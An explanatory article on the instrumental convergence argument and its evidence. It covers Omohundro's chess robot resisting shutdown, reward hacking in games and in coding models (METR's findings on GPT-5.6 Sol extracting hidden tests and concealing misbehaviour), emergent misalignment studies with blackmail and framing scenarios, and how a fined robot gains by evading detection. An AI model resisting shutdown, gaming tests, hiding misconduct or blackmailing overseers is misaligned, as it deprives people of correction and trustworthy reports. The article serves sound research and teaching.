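# Why a Self-Improving Robot Might Break Laws, Harm People or Resist Being Switched Off

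## The chess robot argument and the ideas it uses

The chess robot argument is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Its conclusion is that a robot built only to play chess would, unless its designers took great care, resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources that belong to other people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented it in 2008, and it has become one of the standard reasons for thinking that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. The argument comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper he posted online in November 2007 and published the following February in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.)

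The argument applies to any system that picks actions to reach a goal, so "robot" here includes systems without a body. A chess program would need only a network connection to break into other computers or copy itself. Most of the evidence gathered since then comes from software agents, which are programs that run commands, edit files and use websites on someone's behalf. These agents are now usually built on large language models. Findings about them apply to physical robots only to the extent that both choose their actions in a similar way.

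### From chess to the off switch

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any engineering method, including neural networks and theorem provers.

Real situations involve trade-offs, so the system also needs a way to weigh one result against another. For this Omohundro borrows the utility function from economics, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system ranks higher. Since actions rarely have certain results, the system weights each outcome by its probability:

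expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Economists define a rational agent as one that takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem to argue that real machines would come to behave this way. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, losing resources without getting anything it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Each move looks like an improvement to her, so she drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expects a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove flaws of this kind, when doing so does not take too many resources, and so to become more like the economists' rational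 agent.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose utility function counts games of chess won against good players. Roboticists, Omohundro recalls, usually tell nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" He argues that a future in which the robot is unplugged contains no more chess, so it scores very low, and preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in the chess utility function gives murder a negative weight.

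That last step requires more than the one before it. The robot has to form a belief about how persistent a particular person is and have some means of attack, and violence has to serve its goal better than easier options, such as hiding or playing so well that nobody wants to unplug it. Omohundro does not make that comparison. He does establish the weaker but still uncomfortable point that a pure chess goal gives the robot no reason to avoid violence.

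He derives the other behaviours in the same way. More computing power would help the robot play chess, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If someone changed it to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. Copies in other places would make losing any one machine matter less. Developing better search algorithms would use resources once, but the benefit would last as long as the robot runs.

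Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each of these drives to a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while adults in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that the point applied only to evolved systems.

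The short form makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. It relies on a premise about the goal, a premise about the world, and the word "should". The premise about the world is false for a robot whose only task was a single game that has already finished. "Should" means only that staying on would serve the goal, but the 2008 lecture makes many predictions about what such robots *will* do. Those predictions follow only if the robot notices what would serve its goal and then acts on it.

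Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. In 2013 he recommended building cooperative goals into machines and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, much as human societies restrain people without a conscience. By 2016 he had seen no evidence that finding safe goals was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

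### Bostrom's general version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restates the idea without the chess example. He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a final goal. If someone saves up for a train ticket to visit a friend, the visit is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one. He also argues for two theses.

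The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he sees no reason why an agent very good at these couldn't have calculating the decimals of pi as its only goal. If he is right, we can't assume that a highly intelligent machine will become kind.

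The instrumental convergence thesis generalizes the chess robot argument. Bostrom proposes that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals and, for each, gives conditions under which an agent would have less reason, or no reason, to pursue it.

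| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little use for any particular copy |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | A future version with the same goals will go on serving them | A visible change of goal can win the trust of a partner; a rarely used part of a goal may cost too much to store |
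| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | The agent can get reliable advice, or the extra thinking costs more than it returns |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | Developing the technology and learning to use it cost too much |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve nearly any project | The agent lacks cheap ways to gather or use them, or rivals already hold them |

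Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might suppress. Most adults file a tax return because failing to do so would interfere with nearly everything else they want, and nobody would call that a drive. Similarly, under the thesis, a machine doesn't have to fear death to preserve itself. It only needs a goal that extends into the future and a situation in which it could help achieve that goal if it still existed.

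In a footnote, Bostrom argues that a modest goal may not solve the problem. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility would continue as long as checking carried no relevant penalty and no other action scored higher. A small penalty for using effort or resources would eventually stop the checking, so the example applies to goals without one.

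He also warns against being reassured by an agent's good behaviour. An agent whose only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible may cooperate with people for years because cooperating helps it calculate more. Its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to calculate more by doing something else.

Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about how strongly an agent is pushed towards perfect rationality. He grants that a clever bookmaker could drain money from an agent with inconsistent beliefs by offering it a series of bets that each look good to the agent. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by leaving the inconsistencies alone, and it saves the effort of fixing them. So the pressure towards perfect rationality, which Omohundro's lecture relies on a fair amount, may be rather weak in practice. I think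 the off-switch argument can survive this, since a system needs only modest foresight to see that it will play no chess if it is switched off.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, splits Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of some generic design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. The analysis finds strong support for the weak claim in Omohundro's paper, because at every step the imagined machine gets better at the goal its makers gave it. The strong claim needs further assumptions. Bostrom also varies the strength of his claim, writing "almost any" intelligent agent when he introduces the thesis and "many" in the formal statement. Later mathematical work has raised doubts about how widely the thesis applies.

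### Objectives, rewards and a delivery robot

Omohundro and Bostrom both start with an agent that already has a goal. The behaviour of current AI systems comes mostly from training. Describing training requires some more terms, which a small invented example helps explain.

A company sends out a delivery robot on an eight-hour shift. The robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers. On the lawful route it delivers 10 parcels an hour. If it takes a shortcut over a crossing reserved for pedestrians, it delivers 15. A supervisor can switch the robot off at any time. Nothing else affects its score, so the robot loses no points for breaking a traffic law, injuring someone on the crossing or ignoring the supervisor.

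The objective is the quantity that a system's makers build or train it to make as large as possible, here the total number of points in a shift. The reward is the score a learning system receives during training, here the point that arrives with each parcel. It is a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, which presumably includes parcels on time, no injured pedestrians and no trouble with the police. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each situation: at this corner, with this much battery and this many parcels left, turn left. (The company's written rules are a separate matter.)

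A robot can learn its policy by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. At first it chooses more or less at random. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the policy so that the choices that came before a high score become more likely in similar situations. The robot repeats this, perhaps many thousands of times, often in simulation. Nobody has to program it to use the pedestrian crossing. If it happens to use the crossing a few times and earns points faster, training will tend to make that choice more common, but training can't strengthen a choice the robot never tries.

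A robot can learn a policy that earns many points without having a final goal. It might represent parcels and plan how to deliver more of them, which would make it close to the kind of agent Omohundro describes. Or it might have learned many habits that happened to score well on the streets where it trained. These two kinds of robot could behave identically on an ordinary day but differently when the supervisor goes to switch them off.

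A robot's behavior also depends on what its makers choose to measure. Omohundro's lecture gives the example of a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its utility function is to make the counter as large as possible, the robot can add to the counter directly without playing chess. Omohundro says the problem goes away if the utility function refers to actual games in the world. That remedy is harder to apply to a system that learns from rewards, because the training program can respond only to the score it receives.

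Self-improvement can mean either learning or self-modification. Any learning system, including the delivery robot, improves when training gives it a better policy. Omohundro means self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, its training or the software around it. The delivery robot would be modifying itself if it rewrote its route planner, but not if it only learned a quicker way to the post office.

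### Five claims inside one worry

The worry that a self-improving robot might break laws, harm people or resist being switched off contains at least five independent claims.

1. The goal is an imperfect stand-in for what its makers want. For the delivery robot this is true by construction, since the points leave out pedestrians. A company that scored injuries and traffic offences as well would narrow the gap, and how far it could close the gap is a practical question.
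2. The system finds shortcuts that its makers did not intend. This depends on what the robot can do and what it tries. A robot on rails would have the same flawed points and no way to reach the crossing.
3. Laws and people do not restrain it. A traffic law affects the robot's choice if breaking it costs points, or if the engineers have made the crossing impossible to enter. A law that enters neither the score nor the controls has no hold on a robot that only maximises points.
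4. The system has a reason to resist interference. Here it matters whether the robot's choices take account of parcels it has yet to deliver, and whether it can do anything about the switch. A robot that picks each turn by looking one street ahead has no use for a plan to stay on.
5. Self-improvement strengthens all of this. A better planner might find more shortcuts and more ways around the supervisor. It might equally get better at keeping to whatever limits the engineers did manage to build in.

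People often count evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Suppose the delivery robot takes the crossing all day but halts the moment the supervisor presses the switch. That would support the claims about shortcuts and laws but count against the claim about interference, at least for that robot. A robot that has no shortcut available and has never broken a traffic law could still block the switch because it still has parcels to deliver. According to Omohundro, his chess robot would break into computers to improve its chess even if nobody tried to unplug it, and it would also resist anyone who did try.

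## Unintended shortcuts, and harm to what the goal leaves out

The first two of these claims, about imperfect goals and unintended shortcuts, have the most evidence. When a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking if the score is a training reward. Examples come from video games, simulated robots and commercial coding agents. A system can also do exactly what its makers asked while damaging something they forgot to mention.

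### How a score and its purpose come apart

Specification gaming starts when makers reward a stand-in for something that is hard to measure. Training, or a finished system trying different approaches to a single task, then searches for whatever scores highest. The search compares options by score alone, so it can't distinguish an option that does what the makers wanted from one that scores well for a reason they never considered.

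Suppose the delivery robot injures someone on one shift in ten when it uses the pedestrian crossing and nobody when it takes the lawful route, and that the company would give up 1,000 deliveries to prevent an injury. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot earns 80 points on the lawful route and 120 using the crossing. But once injuries are counted, the crossing is worth only 120 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 deliveries to the company, compared with 80 for the lawful route. A robot that never tries the crossing therefore scores lower but serves the company better. The scoring rule was flawed from the start, but the flaw did no harm until the robot's search reached the crossing. A rule that worked for a robot that searched less thoroughly can therefore fail for one that searches more thoroughly.

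*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes much of the problem to compression. Developers must reduce many values to a single number or pass-or-fail check, and a system can then raise the number while losing some of the values it was meant to represent.

The best-known early example is an agent that learned to play Coast Runners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI described it in 2016. The agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, classes these points as a shaping reward, which is given for steps along the way to make a task easier to learn than it would be with a single reward at the finish. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and on average scored 20 percent higher than human players.

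Engineers can avoid this flaw in shaping rewards by giving the agent points for progress along the course and taking away the same number when it loses that progress, so that going in a full circle earns no net points. This requires someone to define progress, which is easy on a race track and much harder for a task like writing good software.

In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched short video clips of its attempts and picked the better ones, and their choices determined its reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), mentions a similar case in which an agent had to keep down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head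 instead of watering the plants.

The boat's points measured the wrong thing. The hand and the tomato agent had sensible targets, but interfering with the measurement was easier than reaching them. A second camera would have exposed the hand, but it would not have helped with the boat, because the way the boat collected its points was already visible.

### What happens to things the objective omits

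*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard example of harm to something the goal leaves out. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises.

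The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a robot might damage many other things in the room, such as the walls and the electrical sockets. An objective that mentions only the box gives these things no value, so a robot that maximises it would do a great deal of damage to save a second. Amodei and colleagues also argue that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change will more often make things worse than better.

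The vase is in the way by accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave a more systematic reason to expect harm, in a mathematical model that they first presented in 2020. In the model, the things people value compete for the same limited resources. It makes four main assumptions:

- People value some number of features of the world, L, and they are better off with more of any one of them.
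- Resources are limited, and every feature uses some of them. At the limit, more of one feature means less of another.
- The robot's objective rises with some of these features, fewer than L, and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it reaches the highest possible value, or without end if there is no highest value. Nobody stops it or changes its objective.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

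A final state of this kind is not always a disaster, and the second theorem identifies when it is. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) When this condition holds and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, people's utility ends up below any given level, regardless of which features the designers put into the objective or how the robot searches. When the condition fails, some incomplete objectives let the robot raise its score indefinitely without this loss.

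Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Total utility is the sum of four things people value: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100, and each further unit of a feature uses more of the resources than the last. The designers reward the system for revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

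| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score and people's utility rise together in the first half of the process, so anyone who checked the results halfway through would conclude that the objective was good. In the second half, the score rises another 41 percent while utility falls 29 percent and ends below its starting level.

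How much this tells us about real systems depends on the assumptions. The loss in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Unlimited loss requires an omitted feature that can keep getting worse, or at least get very bad before it reaches its floor. Most machines also stop before their score reaches its maximum, as the delivery robot does when its shift ends after eight hours. And some of what people value hardly competes with the robot's task. Making the houses on its route uglier wouldn't help it deliver more parcels, but waiting for pedestrians takes time that it could spend on deliveries.

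### Harm as a means

The robot in the vase example gains nothing from breaking the vase, but in a story the computer scientist Stuart Russell told in 2019, which Thorstad quotes in full, the harm helps the system reach its goal. People ask a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. The system reads the biomedical literature within hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on them, because that is the fastest way to find one that works.

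Harm is a side effect if the plan would still succeed when everything except the harm went ahead, and a means if the plan would fail. If the vase doesn't break, the robot still delivers the box on time, so the breakage is a side effect. If the tumours don't grow, the system has no patients for its trials, so the tumours are a means. A pedestrian whom the delivery robot knocks down on the crossing suffers a side effect. The roboticist whom Omohundro's chess robot attacks is harmed as a means, because the attack protects the robot only if it succeeds.

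The difference affects how hard the harm is to prevent. If walking around the vase takes two extra seconds, a penalty slightly greater than the value of two seconds of work is enough to protect it. A system that needs the tumours has a reason to cause them, and to look for another way if something blocks its first attempt. Mass trials might save it years of research, and its objective counts only speed, so any penalty would have to outweigh years of delay.

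Russell's story requires much more than an incomplete objective. The system must also be able to infect the whole population, and it must take its instruction so literally that Thorstad thinks this unlikely in an advanced system, given how well language models already grasp what people mean. The story illustrates what "as quickly as possible" would permit if taken literally, but it is not evidence of how likely such a system is.

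### Penalties for side effects

Designers can't list everything a robot should avoid damaging, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for changing the world. Amodei and colleagues examined several versions, most of which fail in instructive ways.

The simplest version of the penalty measures how far the world has moved from its starting state and subtracts that distance from the robot's score. The robot would then try to prevent every kind of change, including changes that people make. If someone left a coffee cup on a desk, the robot would have a reason to put it back in the cupboard.

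An obvious fix is to compare the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing safety problems, describes this as the most common approach at the time. One of its worlds is based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. It tests whether an agent avoids changes that can't be undone, such as pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. These methods did well on toy problems, but in a real building it is less clear what "doing nothing" means. If a robot is carrying a heavy box down a staircase, stopping is not harmless. Designers who have a known safe routine can use that as the comparison instead.

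The penalty also needs a way to measure change. A spinning fan can count as constantly changing or as staying the same, depending on how the designers describe the room. Some changes also matter far more than others. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a robot may knock over a vase, but not an inhabited building, to save someone's life. To apply that rule, the robot would need to know the value of everything around it relative to its task. Designers turned to a general penalty because they could not write that information down. In some tasks, damage is unavoidable. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a rug and may dirty the rug.

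Another idea is to penalise the robot for being in a position to cause damage, so that it doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. This measure doesn't reflect how much harm an action could do. A button that cuts off power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent has just two choices, to press it or not. Penalising empowerment can also encourage damage. A robot could lower its empowerment by smashing a vase now, since it would no longer be able to smash it later.

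Even a perfect penalty can block improvements, as the recommendation example shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every omitted feature exactly as it was, and its objective ranks the remaining features as people would, each gain in its score is a real gain for people. At the start of the table, however, diversity and well-being stand at 7 each and already use 98 of the 100 units of resources. Revenue and engagement share the other two units and stand at 1 each, which is the highest sum two units allow. The system therefore could not raise its score, and total utility would stay at 16, although 20 was possible.

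Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At the start of the table, a unit of resources spent on revenue or engagement adds seven times as much to total utility as a unit spent on diversity or well-being, so it is right to reward revenue and engagement. By the halfway stage all four add equally, and the designers should stop the system. This method guarantees an improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in score, only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also warn that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective. Their remedy therefore relies on the kind of correction that Omohundro expected his chess robot to resist.

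### Cheating by language models

The boat and the hand were simple systems that found their exploits by trial and error during training. Current language models can also find exploits by reasoning about a task they have never seen. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several models to win at chess against a much stronger program. The models had access to the computer running the game, and some tried to tamper with the game, for example by altering or deleting the opposing program. The models that did this without prompting were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act. Older models, including GPT-4o, tended to try it only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

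The experiment is a clear example of specification gaming, since "win" was meant as "win by playing chess". It is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary work, because the opponent was too strong to beat fairly and a model with access to the whole computer could reasonably have thought the task was a puzzle about computers.

Cheating has since become common enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by roughly how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

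METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

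| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these is a good estimate of what the model can do. The first treats every task on which the model cheated as beyond its ability, although it might have solved some of them honestly. The last gives the model full credit for finding holes in the tests. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors.

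The problem arises because the test mixes ability with propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents inside the company. A later model that appeared to cheat much less could worry METR more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

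Other measurements confirm that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tools and opportunities to cheat. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both made by the AI company Anthropic, to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model. For GPT-4o it was 0.9 percent. But *SpecBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated in 84 percent of its runs on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks that require a model to write fast code for graphics processors. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of the three models there, at 70.5 percent.

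The two tests define and detect cheating differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The tasks also differ in how much a model can gain by cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which left it little to gain. Code can nearly always be faster, so on Kernel-Bench a model can usually still raise its score by fooling the timer. This is a guess about the cause, but it fits another result in *SpecBench*, where the gap between the measured score and real performance widened as models had more steps to improve their work.

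*SpecBench* also tested a countermeasure called retrospection. The version that worked best on Kernel-Bench lowered the average rate of cheating there from 78.5 to 59.1 percent, but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems. The rate also does not measure how much the cheating distorts the results. GPT-5.1-Codex cheated least often on Kernel-Bench but had the largest average gap between measured and real performance.

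Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether coding models still try to cheat when cheating can't succeed. He gave them repair tasks from large open-source projects, cut off their network access and removed the later versions of the code that contained the answers. Nearly all the models still searched the machine for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks and after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that they learned the habit in training environments where the answer could be found. His broad definition of cheating includes looking through the list of installed software, which a programmer might do for good reasons, so the result is better evidence that models search widely when they get stuck than that they know they are doing something wrong.

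### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that cheats on a coding test does limited damage, but learning to cheat might also change how it behaves elsewhere, which would be more serious. Anthropic studied this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic's researchers first gave models information about ways to cheat, either in their instructions or in made-up documents during an earlier stage of training. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the company really used, where those cheats worked. Finally, they tested the models in situations unrelated to coding tests.

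The cheating did lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the findings, reporting that the models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Anthropic also found a simple remedy, known as inoculation prompting. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. One explanation is that a model has learned from its training text to associate cheating with bad character in general. Cheating would then strengthen other bad behaviour only when it went against instructions.

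Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose internal parameters are public. They used 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. They then checked for misconduct in conversations with an automated auditor and in two invented office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the use of AI. Misconduct rose clearly in training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat or in runs with an inoculation prompt.

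The researchers also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its combined misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated opinion of cheating evidently predicted poorly how further training would affect it.

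Cheating spreads to other misconduct less reliably than these results suggest. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four public models and got consistent cheating but inconsistent misconduct. In their most affected runs with hints in the instructions, misconduct averaged about 4 to 6 percent across the tests, and most of the increase came from a few tests. One small model, Olmo 7B, framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials after one training run and in 39 percent after another that differed only in its random starting conditions. When the researchers combined the documents with the hints, misconduct in the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, went down. Jose and Stastny add that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this replication.

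Models can also learn to cheat with almost no spread to other kinds of misconduct. GPT-OSS-120B and another public model, Kimi K2.5, learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks by trial and error alone, without documents or hints about the methods. They cheated often, sometimes on tasks unlike those in their training, yet learning to cheat caused essentially no rise in their scores on Anthropic's misconduct tests. The findings so far support the claim that learned cheating can spread to other behaviour, depending on the model and how it came to know about cheating, but not a general rule that a cheating model will turn against people.

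### Exploiting a score without wanting to survive

The Coast Runners agent circled for points because circling scored well in training. It needed no idea of itself, the future beyond the game or anyone who might switch it off. A coding model can likewise write the expected answers into its program without any such ideas. Its task ends when it submits the program, and the trick would work just as well if the model never ran again. Even deleting an opponent at chess, which looks aggressive, requires only an instruction to win and access to the right file.

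Some of the behaviour in these experiments comes closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. METR mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and a model that blackmails someone to keep out a monitoring system is acting against human control. But neither example shows that the model valued its own survival, because a model that cheats also scores better if testers don't catch it, and researchers had built the blackmail scenario to make blackmail possible.

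## How an optimiser treats a law

An optimiser, meaning any system that picks whatever option scores highest, can break a law without being hostile to it. Its makers can leave the law out of the scoring, subtract points from options that break it, or exclude those options before scoring the rest. The delivery robot behaves differently in each case.

### A law as a price

If the law appears nowhere in the calculation, the robot follows a single instruction:

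choose the policy with the highest expected reward

The delivery robot therefore uses the pedestrian crossing, which earns it 15 points an hour instead of 10, even if its owners face prison for the offence.

The company could instead fine the robot. The standard analysis of fines comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offender as someone who compares the expected utility of committing a crime with that of obeying the law. Becker thought that this ordinary analysis of choice could replace special theories about the psychology of criminals. His formula is:

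expected utility of an offence = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offender gains, f is the cost of the punishment, and U turns income into utility. If every point is worth the same to the offender, the formula reduces to Y − p × f, the gain minus the expected fine.

Suppose the robot loses 10 points each time someone catches it on the crossing, and it has a 5 percent chance of being caught on each trip. In an hour it makes 15 trips and expects to lose 15 × 0.05 × 10 = 7.5 points. That leaves 7.5 points, less than the 10 it could earn lawfully, so it obeys. If the chance of being caught were below about 3.3 percent, it would expect to earn more by breaking the law, and would break it.

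| Chance of being caught, per trip | Expected fines per hour | Points per hour on the crossing | Points per hour on the lawful route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | Lawful route |
| 3.3% | 5 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 1% | 1.5 | 13.5 | 10 | Crossing |
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 10 | Crossing |

A robot that faces a 5 percent chance of detection earns 10 points an hour by obeying. If it could lower the chance to 1 percent, for example by using the crossing only when no patrol is near, it would earn 13.5. That reduction is therefore worth 3.5 points an hour to the robot, and it would give up any smaller amount to get it. The robot has this incentive to hide even though nobody told it to, because the fine applies only to offences somebody notices. It will act on the incentive only if its search finds a way to avoid notice.

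The company could raise the fine. At a 1 percent chance of detection, any fine above 33.3 points makes the robot obey, and a fine of 1,000 points keeps it off the crossing until the chance falls below about 1 in 3,000. But a very large fine creates another problem if the robot sometimes breaks the law by accident. If it strays onto the crossing on 1 in 100 of its lawful trips, and somebody notices 5 percent of these mistakes, it loses an average of 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 points an hour, half its earnings. Hiding its mistakes would then be worth 5 points an hour, even if it never used the shortcut on purpose.

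### A law as a limit

Engineers can also treat a law as a limit that no reward can buy off. The usual mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a second running total, called the cost, and a maximum for it, d:

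choose the policy with the highest expected total reward, among policies whose expected total cost is at most d

For the delivery robot, let the cost be 1 for each trip over the crossing. If the limit d is zero, the robot has to take the lawful route and earns 10 points an hour. It would still take that route if the company raised the reward for a parcel to 1,000 points, whereas a reward that large would outweigh a fine of 10 points. The chance of being caught no longer affects the robot's choice, so it gains nothing by avoiding the police.

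A limit above zero works as an allowance, and an optimiser will use all of it if that raises the score. Suppose a trip over the crossing takes four minutes and a lawful trip takes six. If the company allows three crossings an hour, the robot can make three trips over the crossing in 12 minutes and eight lawful trips in the remaining 48, delivering 11 parcels instead of 10. The limit also applies to an average, so a robot that meets it over many shifts may exceed it on a particular day. Many training methods enforce the limit with a penalty that rises while the robot is over it and falls while it is under. This penalises violations during training rather than ruling them out, so the robot may end up close to the limit but not within it.

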